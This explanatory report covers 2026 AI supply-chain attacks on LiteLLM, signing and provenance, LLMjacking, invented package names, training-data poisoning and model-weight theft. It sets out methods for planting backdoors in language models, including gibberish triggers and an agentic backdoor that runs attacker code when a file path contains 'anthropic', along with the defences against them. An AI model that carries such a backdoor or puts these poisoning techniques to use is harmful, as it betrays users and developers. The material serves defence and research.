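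Pinning a package to one version also keeps that version's flaws. In March LiteLLM advised users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier until a clean release was ready. It later disclosed a flaw in how the gateway checked API keys, affecting versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. Anyone who pinned 1.82.6 and never upgraded avoided the malware but still had that flaw.

A middle course is to wait a few days before installing any new version, except for urgent fixes. Both of the 2026 attacks on LiteLLM lasted less than two hours on PyPI, so a one-day delay would have avoided them. But waiting only helps if somebody finds the malware in the meantime. In March, it was found because a user installed the package straight away and the package crashed. If everyone waited, detection would depend on the companies that scan new packages as they appear.

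Some users can avoid the risk of a compromised package by writing the code they need themselves. In May 2026 attackers published a malicious version of Mistral AI's Python package as part of a campaign that also hit more than 170 packages on npm, the JavaScript package registry. LiteLLM was unaffected because its developers had written their own code to send requests to Mistral's service instead of using the package.

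Short-lived publishing credentials reduce the risk from stolen tokens. PyPI has offered them since 2023 as Trusted Publishing. A project's owners register the automated workflow that may publish the package. When the workflow runs, the build service confirms its identity and PyPI issues a token that expires within minutes. If LiteLLM had used Trusted Publishing and cancelled its older tokens, TeamPCP could not have uploaded its versions the way it did. But Trusted Publishing verifies only which workflow sent the file, not who started the workflow or what went into the build.

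A digital signature links a file to a key. The publisher computes the hash H(f) of a file f and signs it with a private key k:

s = Sign(k, H(f))

Anyone with the matching public key K can run Verify(K, H(f), s), which succeeds only if the file is unchanged and whoever made s could use k. The check therefore catches a file altered on a download server, but it does not show that the key holder was honest or had looked at the file.

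A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which source and which build process produced a file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), the main standard for these attestations, defines three build levels above zero. The first requires that provenance exists, the second that a hosted build service signs it, and the third that the service isolates each build and keeps the signing key out of reach of the project's own scripts. At the third level, an attacker who controls those scripts should not be able to forge the record of the build's origin, but can still build malware and get an accurate attestation for it. Users benefit only if they decide in advance which source they expect and reject files from any other.

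Signing works slightly differently for models because they consist of many files. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool, which computes a hash for each file, including the weights and the tokenizer, and signs the list of hashes. A user can then detect an altered weight or a substituted settings file. However, a signature doesn't show that the training data was clean, and the malicious supplier in Gu and colleagues' experiments could have signed a backdoored network. A signature also doesn't make an unsafe file format safe to open.

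An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of the models, datasets and software in an AI system. Two formats for software inventories, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and data. An inventory is most useful after an attack. A company with one for every system could have searched for LiteLLM 1.82.7 in minutes. LiteLLM's March post instead offered scripts to search build logs for the compromised versions, because a build machine often exists only for one job. An inventory lists only what its author or tool recorded, and it cannot prove that the list is complete or that anything on it is harmless.

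### October 2026: the pipeline itself

LiteLLM's Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traced the second compromise to a configuration file that somebody had mistakenly put in a public repository on 27 May. The file contained the master key to LiteLLM's Agent Platform, a tool for running AI agents. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the team quickly removed the file and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key.

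On 10 October an unidentified attacker used the key to enter the platform. The agents there had a GitHub token so that they could propose changes to LiteLLM's code. The token was unrestricted and belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, so it gave the attacker control of every repository. Within minutes of 22:11 UTC the attacker had added workflows to two internal repositories to collect two senior engineers' tokens, and then deleted the records of the workflow runs.

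The attacker published nothing for eleven days. Releases normally required approval from the account tied to the office laptop. Earlier in the week of 21 October, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release, in order to deliver bug fixes to customers more often. On the 21st the attacker overrode the protection on the release pipeline and changed the build's source from BerriAI/litellm to Berri-AI/litellm, a lookalike repository. The attacker then used one stolen account to start the release and another to approve it.

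| Step in the attack (UTC) | Control that would have stopped it | Was it in place? |
|---|---|---|
| 27 May: an employee's commit makes the master key public | A check that blocks keys before they reach a public repository | Not effectively; the team noticed only after publication |
| 10 October: the attacker logs in with the key | Cancelling the key in May | No; the team intended to but did not |
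| 10 October: the attacker takes the owner's token from the Agent Platform | A separate account for agents that can only propose changes | No |
| 10 October, 22:11: new workflows collect two engineers' tokens | Keeping secrets away from workflows nobody has reviewed | Apparently not |
| 21 October, 10:08 to 11:08: the attacker changes the release pipeline | Protection that one owner cannot override alone | Partly; there was protection, but the owner's token could override it |
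| 21 October: two stolen accounts start and approve the release | Approval by the account tied to the office laptop | No; LiteLLM had relaxed the rule that week |
| 21 October: the pipeline builds from the lookalike repository | An independent check that the source is BerriAI/litellm | None that stopped the release |
| 21 October, 11:39 to 11:46: the pipeline publishes the package and Docker images | An independent comparison of the package with the official source | None that stopped the release |
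| From 11:39: users install version 1.107.0 | Pinned versions with hashes, or a waiting period | Varied by user |

Cancelling the key would have been the easiest of these controls. Using a restricted token would have been nearly as easy, and would also have limited the damage from any other break-in at the Agent Platform.

Approval by two engineers looked like a reasonable substitute for the laptop. If an attacker has a 1% chance of stealing any one engineer's token and the thefts are independent, the chance of getting both is

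0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. (The 1% is invented.) But the thefts were not independent, since the owner's token let the attacker collect the other two. Once the first theft had succeeded, the second approval added little. The laptop would have been a better barrier because it was a physical object outside GitHub, although an attacker with an owner's powers might have found a way to remove that rule as well.

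PyPI received the package at 11:39. Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported it at 12:06, and PyPI quarantined it at 13:23. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) notes that some were tagged "latest" and "main-stable". Docker users had been safe in March, but those who relied on these tags were exposed in October. Customers using LiteLLM's private registry were not affected.

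The security company Wiz put the number of PyPI downloads of the compromised package at about 49,000, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Another company, Socket, estimates that LiteLLM gets about 23 million downloads a week. That rate implies roughly 237,000 downloads in the 104 minutes that the compromised package was available, so about four in five may have been of older versions, perhaps because many users had pinned one. The number of downloads is not the number of victims, because one pipeline can download the same package many times and some downloads come from researchers. Wiz's figure also excludes the Docker images.

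Like the second March version, the malware ran whenever Python started. It also installed a background program that checked a GitHub page every hour for the address of further code to run (The Hacker News, *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, 2026). Removing LiteLLM with Python's package installer would start Python and run the malware again, so LiteLLM told people to delete the files directly first.

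Early news reports give a different account of how the attacker got the tokens. LiteLLM initially suspected that they had come from the logs of an internal gateway exposed to the internet. Its engineers had found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, sometimes included a user's GitHub token in a response, which a gateway could record. Jensen and Wang replaced this explanation two days later. Logging responses is still a risk for other companies that run gateways.

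### Why the signature was valid

LiteLLM wrote afterwards that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious version. In the formula above, f was now the attacker's file, but the pipeline could still use k, so it computed a genuine signature and Verify succeeded. That result was correct, because Verify tests whether LiteLLM's release process produced the file, and the attacker was running that process. Short-lived publishing credentials did not help either, because PyPI was set up to accept files from that workflow and the malicious file came from it.

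Provenance came closer to exposing the attack. The Docker image's build records listed Berri-AI/litellm as the source, so a user whose software was set to accept only images built from BerriAI/litellm could have rejected it. This check can fail because some attestations identify the repository that holds the workflow but not every repository from which the workflow fetches code. An attacker with an owner's permissions could also have put the malware in the real repository, though that would have been riskier because anyone can read the public code.

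Comparing the packages with their public source would have revealed both attacks. In March there was no matching release on GitHub, and in October the official source for version 1.107.0 contained no malware. After the March attack, LiteLLM compared older packages with their source code to confirm that they were clean. To make this a routine defence, someone outside the release pipeline has to rebuild each version and check that the result matches the published package. This is difficult when small differences between build machines change the file.

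LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October and moved to keyless signing in November. With keyless signing, the pipeline gets a temporary certificate for each release, so there is no stored key to steal, and the signature goes into a public log. Keyless signing would not have stopped the October attack, because the attacker never needed to take the key out of the pipeline.

### The resale of stolen AI access

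Martin reports that within about four and a half hours of the October upload, the attacker was using stolen Amazon logins to check which AI models the accounts could access. The malware also searched LiteLLM's database for stored provider keys and looked for the login files of coding assistants such as Codex and Claude.

Wiz linked this behaviour to LLMjacking, in which criminals run AI models on somebody else's account. The security company Sysdig introduced the term in May 2024, after finding attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to test access to models from several providers. The attackers had software that could pass other people's requests through the stolen accounts, which would let them sell access without handing over the credentials. Sysdig estimated that such an attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day.

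Resellers of stolen access can undercut the official price because the victim pays for the computing. Their customers may also want access that a provider would refuse them, or any abuse to appear under another company's name. In January 2025 Microsoft announced a lawsuit against a group it accused of using stolen keys to its Azure OpenAI service, bypassing the service's restrictions and selling the access to others.

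Criminals sell more than stolen AI keys. SOCRadar reports that brokers were offering the March data on Telegram and that it was tied to a ransomware programme, though this is a security vendor's account. Spending limits and alerts cap the loss from a stolen AI key, but they don't limit the damage from a stolen database password.

### Package names that coding assistants invent

An attacker may not need to compromise anything if a coding assistant recommends a package that does not exist, because the attacker can register the name on PyPI and wait for somebody to install it.

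In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Joseph Spracklen and colleagues measured how often this could happen. They had 16 language models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code and checked the recommended packages against lists of real ones. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open models did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different names.

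An invented package name is useful to an attacker only if it comes up again. The team took 500 prompts that had produced invented names and ran each ten more times. The same name appeared every time in 43% of cases and never reappeared in 39%. An attacker could therefore ask a model ordinary programming questions and note which invented names it repeats.

If an assistant recommends ten packages and each has an independent 5.2% chance of being invented, the chance of at least one invention is

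1 − 0.948¹⁰ ≈ 41%

This overstates the risk for everyday work, because invented package names are probably concentrated in unusual tasks. The study also tested older models such as GPT-4 Turbo, so its rates are a poor guide to assistants in 2026. Many current assistants can search a registry before recommending a package, but this check only helps until an attacker registers the invented name.

People install packages whose names AI models have invented. In an experiment reported in 2024, the researcher Bar Lanyado registered `huggingface-cli`, a name that models had invented for a real Hugging Face tool, and uploaded an empty package. It received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. There is much less evidence that criminals have profited from registering invented names than that they have stolen publishing credentials.

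Hashes and signatures offer no protection here, because the attacker owns the name and can validly sign the package. A company can instead let its developers and coding agents install only approved packages. It can also hold back any package that is new or has few users, which would catch most newly registered names but also delay some legitimate packages.

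## Poisoned training data, 2023 to 2026

Attackers can exploit training data the same way they exploit invented package names, by registering a name that nobody owns. This works because large models learn from web pages and images whose addresses can change owners.

Researchers once assembled datasets of a few thousand examples by hand. By 2023 the largest had billions, far too many for anyone to check. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) explains that people accepted this because neural networks cope well with random errors. But an attacker's errors are not random. Hundreds of earlier papers had studied what poisoned examples could do, usually assuming that the attacker could get them into the dataset. Carlini and colleagues found two ways an attacker could do this.

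### Buying the addresses in a dataset

To save storage and avoid privacy and copyright problems, the maintainers of many image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with a caption for each picture, and users download the pictures themselves. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses.

In 2023, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, for $60 a year. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of it, or 0.61% of FaceScrub, a much smaller dataset from 2014. Older datasets have more expired domains, but new ones have some too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released, 0.1% of its images were already on domains that an attacker could buy for less than $1,000 in total.

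To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the team bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and answered every request with a "not found" error. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

The researchers tested the effect of poisoning on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. They could not change the captions, so they replaced images whose captions already suited the attack. In 60% of cases, the trained model gave a chosen picture the wrong label they wanted. In a second test, they got an image filter to classify a chosen picture as obscene more than 90% of the time.

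### Editing a page just before it is copied

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and other editors often undo vandalism within minutes. But developers usually train on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which keep a bad edit even if somebody removes it from the live page a minute later.

Wikipedia's software took its English snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, copying the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. An attacker could therefore estimate the time t at which it would reach a given article:

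t ≈ t₀ + (t′ − t₀′)

Here t₀ is the start of the new snapshot, t₀′ the start of the previous one, and t′ the time at which the previous one reached the article. If the previous snapshot took nine hours to reach the article, the new one will take about nine hours too. Most predictions were accurate to within about 30 minutes. Since roughly a third of corrections came more than an hour after the edit, a well-timed change had a fair chance of getting into the snapshot.

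Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, with estimates for other languages ranging from 0.95% to 25.3%. They worked from edit records and changed nothing on the site. A real attacker would face edit limits and bans, so the 6.5% figure is a better measure of how many articles are exposed than of how many one person could alter.

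### Leaving comments

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open collection of training text. Most of the rest comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment posted on a random page in this archive would end up in training data. They multiplied the share of pages with comments, the share of comments that survive when software extracts the text, and the share of those pages that pass the quality filters:

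0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

To get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset, an attacker would have to comment on about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with software that posts comments automatically. Graf and colleagues simulated the comments rather than posting them on real sites, some of which may block such software. They also tested only Dolma 3's filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones. Advertisements, another way to put text on other people's pages, did not work because the archive saves pages before the advertisements load.

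### Why 250 documents may be enough

The target of 250 pages comes from an experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens (the units of text a model processes). This was meant to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Digital Watch's *Study warns that LLMs are vulnerable to minimal tampering* gives "sudo" as an example trigger.

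One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked on models of every size tested. The team measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant noticeably garbled text, and with 250 documents the increase was over 200. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet they were about as easy to poison, possibly because larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which would offset the smaller share of poisoned documents.

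Before this study, researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share of the training data. If the share were 0.1%, poisoning a collection of one million documents would take 1,000 documents, and poisoning a collection of one billion would take a million. The sheer size of the data would then protect the largest models. With a fixed count, the attacker needs only

250 / 1,000,000 = 0.025%

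of the smaller collection and

250 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.000025%

of the larger one. A developer who adds more web text gives the attacker more places to put the same 250 documents.

Anthropic's own summary limits the result to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the result does not prove 250 documents could teach one of today's largest models to steal data. Souly and colleagues also found the same pattern when they poisoned the fine-tuning of a finished model to make it comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

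Graf and colleagues therefore based their figure of 190,000 pages on a threshold for a different kind of text. Their simulated comments were short, plausible questions and answers, whereas Souly's documents were mostly gibberish, which a quality filter might reject.

### False medical information

An attacker can also poison a model without a trigger, by planting false claims in its training data. Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated this in a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*. They put medical misinformation into a popular training dataset, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US government health agency. NYU Langone, the New York medical centre where the research took place, reports that corrupting as little as 0.001% of the data significantly increased the risk of medical harm.

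In a collection of one trillion tokens, 0.001% is 10 million tokens, or about 10,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each. That is far more than 250 documents, but a determined group could write that many articles with a language model. People who believe this misinformation have already put some of it on the web, so a developer has reason to check medical text even if no one attacks.

Standard tests may not reveal the damage. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, a separate study from 2025, found that models fine-tuned on poisoned data scored almost the same on medical benchmarks as clean models. A benchmark covers only a sample of medical knowledge, so an attacker can target a subject it leaves out.

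### Does the poison survive later training?

After pretraining a model on web text, developers use smaller, more carefully chosen datasets to teach it to answer questions, refuse harmful requests and use tools. This post-training might remove whatever an attacker planted. Souly and colleagues did not test realistic post-training, though they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors.

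Evidence from other studies is mixed on whether poisoning survives later training. In experiments published in 2024, researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data with four aims. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the attacks that made the model produce gibberish, spread false beliefs or reveal its prompt measurably outlasted post-training. The attack that made it comply with harmful requests did not last as well. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, could deactivate a backdoor planted during earlier fine-tuning.

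Graf and colleagues poisoned training data to make models favour one option over another, such as Citroën over Renault. When 0.1% of the data was poisoned, their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) favoured the attacker's choice 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced the difference to 2.6 points. The smallest model kept about 40% of its bias, a larger share than the bigger models kept.

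Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend with a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then turned them into agents that type commands on a user's computer. In the poisoned documents, which looked like ordinary technical notes, a certain trigger called for a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could replace that program at any time without changing the model again.

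One trigger was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a target company's computers. The table shows how often each trigger worked once all the clean post-training was complete.

| Model size (parameters) | File path containing "anthropic" | Rare string |
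|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These percentages make the backdoor look more reliable than it is, because Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each task and counted a success if any attempt produced the command. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would give 92.7%. That may be enough for an attacker, since an agent in daily use would encounter the trigger many times. Without the trigger, the models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and their scores on general tests matched those of clean models.

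When the team cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the attack's success rate fell from 20.0% to 1.4% in a single run of the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare-string trigger. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 longer documents Souly used. A backdoor that still runs a harmful command after post-training therefore seems much harder to plant than one that produces gibberish, though the team did not try such small amounts of poison with the file-path trigger, which worked far better.

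Post-training may mainly remove the behaviour it addresses. Safety training includes many harmful requests, which could explain why backdoors involving them tended to fade. Little in Hu's clean data would have contradicted the planted rule about file paths. But this does not explain why Graf's models lost their preference for Citroën. Graf's team also measured a shift in preference, while Hu's measured whether there was at least one success in 32 attempts. Neither team tested a model with more than 4 billion parameters, so it is unclear which trend would hold for much larger commercial models.

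### Hashes, delays and source records

Maintainers can best defend against someone who buys an expired domain by publishing a hash of each image for the user's software to check, as it would for a pinned package. Knowing about the check doesn't help the attacker, because nobody knows how to make a different image with the same hash under a modern hash function such as SHA-256.

Websites often resize or re-encode images for harmless reasons, and a strict hash check rejects these too. Carlini and colleagues checked a dataset that had 3.3 million images in 2018. Five years later, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes, so a strict check would discard most of the available images. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned image that still matches. Neither kind of hash detects images that were poisoned before the maintainer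 collected them.

Two of the ten datasets, both small collections of faces, had hashes before the team's warning. For each, the team looked at the six most popular download scripts and found only one that checked the hashes. This suggests people assumed the data was trustworthy, although some may have skipped the check because it was inconvenient. After the warning, six datasets gained hashes, but three large ones released later had none.

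For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order over a whole day. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism, so a randomly timed edit would be gone before the copy was made in about

1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

of cases. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Both estimates rely on past vandalism by people who were not trying to beat these defences. An attacker who knew about them could pick articles that few people read, make subtle changes or use several accounts to repeat an edit.

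Developers can also record where and when they collected each document, which helps them find and remove bad data once somebody has identified the source. A record that contains only the domain name would not show a change of owner. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can comment without logging in, but they did not test this.

### Filters that know the attack

Ordinary filters are designed to remove low-quality text, but poisoned text doesn't have to be low-quality. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, the filters removed about 94% of pages with planted comments, but also about 93% of pages with ordinary comments. An attacker can download the public filters and test comments on them before posting. Rewriting the training text with a language model removed the gibberish but left about two-thirds of the false claims.

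In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested filters much more severely. For example, they told a language model to love the United Kingdom and had it write short answers to everyday questions. They then deleted every answer in which they could detect this attitude. The remaining answers looked harmless, such as a conversion of 15°C to 59°F, but other models fine-tuned on them still came to favour the United Kingdom.

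None of the 11 defences tried on the data reliably stopped the attack. One paraphrased every answer. Another used a language model that was given exact details of how the attack worked and which country it favoured, which defenders would rarely know. However, the main experiments assumed a lot of access, because the attacker wrote the entire fine-tuning dataset. Unlike in Souly's experiments, the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, so mixing in clean data from another supplier should weaken it.

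### Searching a finished model for triggers

A developer who cannot clean the data can still examine the trained model. Draganov and colleagues found that questioning a model sometimes revealed their attack, though less often when the model showed the bias only after being given a password.

Microsoft has built a scanner that tries to get a model to repeat pieces of its poisoned training data, then searches those pieces for a trigger. It found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags one in ten would still have about a 25% chance of raising no false alarms. The method may also work poorly when the trigger is a topic rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026)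 tried the idea on a backdoor of this kind, and only one of the 512 pieces of text it extracted was related to the backdoor.

That paper's own method searches for prompts close to the trigger. For a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, it ranked words such as "deploy" highest. None of them set off the backdoor, but they would point an investigator towards the trigger. Both methods were tested on known backdoors, and an attacker who had studied either one might design a backdoor that it misses.

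Because none of these checks can guarantee a clean model, Hu and colleagues recommend giving agents only the permissions they need and requiring human approval for risky commands. These measures could stop the researchers' attack whatever triggers it.

### Has anyone poisoned a model in use?

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that somebody had already bought expired domains to poison a dataset. In one dataset they found a single domain that served different images after changing hands, but the new owner was only showing advertisements. They also checked a few thousand domains in LAION-400M and found nothing malicious. Their data ended in August 2022. In 2026, Graf, Hu and their colleagues described experiments but named no deployed model harmed by poisoned web data.

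The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because backdoors stay hidden and a model that gives bad medical advice may have learned it from someone who was wrong. Companies also rarely publish the training data for their commercial models, so outsiders cannot repeat Carlini's search on that data.

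## Theft of models and the security of AI laboratories, 2023 to 2026

Anyone can copy much of a language model's training data from the open web, but the weights exist only where the developer puts them, and they contain most of what the developer paid for. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids that cost, as well as the research and data collection. To use them, the thief needs enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which it might be possible to infer from the weights. RAND put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

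The owner may not notice the theft, because its own copy is still there. It also can't cancel stolen weights the way it could cancel a stolen password, because the weights work without a connection to the owner's servers.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan, and people began sharing them over BitTorrent, a network with no central server to shut down. At two bytes per parameter, the largest model took up

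65 billion × 2 bytes = 130 GB

which fits on a cheap portable drive. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the weights stayed in circulation. Hobbyists were soon running the smaller models on laptops, and in July Meta published the next version for almost anyone to download.

According to RAND, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their time have leaked permanently. One is Meta's LLaMA. The other is a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive said in January 2024 that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. No one had to break into Mistral, and probably no one broke into Meta either, since it had already entrusted the weights to many outside researchers.

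### A break-in that OpenAI kept quiet

In July 2024 The New York Times reported that an intruder had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

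Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote to the board after the break-in that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. It disputed his description of its security and said his concerns had not led to the dismissal.

These events are mixed evidence on whether the company assumed that AI developers were not targets. Some employees did not assume this, and by October 2023 the company publicly rejected it too, telling VentureBeat that it was investing in protection against insiders and gave its unreleased weights to nobody except Microsoft. But it did not ask the FBI to check whether the intruder was a foreign spy, as it might have done if it had expected spies.

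### What Linwei Ding took

The best-documented case of theft from an AI developer is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes the theft of more than 2,000 pages covering chips, network cards and supercomputer software, but does not mention model weights.

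In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's espionage convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) describes. They required proof that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, and Chhabria found the evidence insufficient. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as finding no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought did not reflect how serious the theft was. Ding is appealing. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him, as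 Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026) reports.

The case, as the court upheld it, is one of theft by an employee who was starting his own company. People often cite it as an example of a state stealing AI technology, but it is better evidence of how much an insider can do. According to the original indictment, Ding pasted material into the Notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to his own cloud account. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors also said he had an intern use his Google badge so that he would appear to be at the office while he was in China.

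Two thousand pages of text take up very little space, so an alarm set off by large transfers would probably have missed them. Model weights are easier to guard this way because the files are so big. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the earlier report's method to research secrets and notes that a person can pass some of them on in a brief conversation or by letting someone see a screen.

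### RAND's 38 routes to the weights

For the 2024 report, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND interviewed 32 experts, including staff from AI companies and government specialists in information security. They listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real organisations, though mostly to steal other things.

One cheap route is a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. In a break-in at LastPass, which stores people's passwords, the attackers began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, although a fix had been available for more than two years. Other routes include bribing an employee, getting an accomplice hired, compromising a software supplier, measuring signals that leak from hardware and, at the extreme, an armed break-in.

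The experts rated how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. They largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but differed much more on physical break-ins, human spies and what the strongest states could do. Eight of the routes seemed feasible for states but not for criminals or other weaker attackers, so a company that plans only for criminals may never consider them.

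Strong protection against one route does not make up for weak protection against another. Suppose there are nine independent routes. Eight have a 1% chance of success, and the ninth, a forgotten copy of the weights on a badly protected server, has a 50% chance. Calculated in the same way as the risk from many software packages, the attacker's overall chance is about 54%. Halving the risk on all eight good routes reduces it only to 52%, whereas bringing the forgotten server up to the standard of the rest reduces it to 9%. (These figures are invented.)

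### Five security levels

RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class of attacker. Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs, least privilege |
| SL2 | Professionals making untargeted or moderate efforts | Weights kept on servers and never on personal devices, a log of all sensitive access, outside security reviews |
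| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Central storage, software that lets staff use weights without copying them, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no connection to outside networks, supervision of everyone who enters, eight independent layers |

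SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. SL5 was not achievable in 2024. RAND thought that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies and that some of the work could take years.

The word "independent" matters in the table. LiteLLM's two approvals for a release would not have counted as two layers.

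### Keeping the weights in one place

A company cannot guard copies of its model that it doesn't know about, so central storage comes before most other measures. Researchers tend to make copies to run experiments quickly. Under SL3, they instead work through a restricted program that lets them send the model a question or start a training run, but not download the model file.

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. A restricted program eases this conflict because it lets hundreds of people use a model that only a few can copy.

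Limits on outgoing data exploit the difference in size between weights and answers. If the weights take up S bytes and the attacker can send out r bytes per second, copying them takes

t = S / r

Suppose a model takes up two terabytes and a server writes 10,000 tokens a second for customers. At about four bytes per token, the server needs to send only 40 kilobytes a second. If its output were capped at that rate, a thief who used the whole allowance would need about 19 months to copy the weights. But a large company may run a thousand such servers. A thief who controlled all of them could send a different part of the file through each and finish in about 14 hours.

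This may help explain why the experts argued about these limits too. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others said they would not work and would severely hamper legitimate use. In the example above, the limit works well against an attacker who has taken over one machine, but if the attacker has taken over the whole service, it mainly gives the company time to notice that its customers are no longer getting answers.

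### Confidential computing

Encryption can protect weights on a disk or in transit, but a processor has to decrypt them to use them. Anyone who controls the machine may then be able to read them from its memory. Confidential computing gives the processor a protected area that even the machine's administrator cannot read. A white paper from Anthropic describes how a chatbot service can use the technique to protect the weights, the customers' messages or both.

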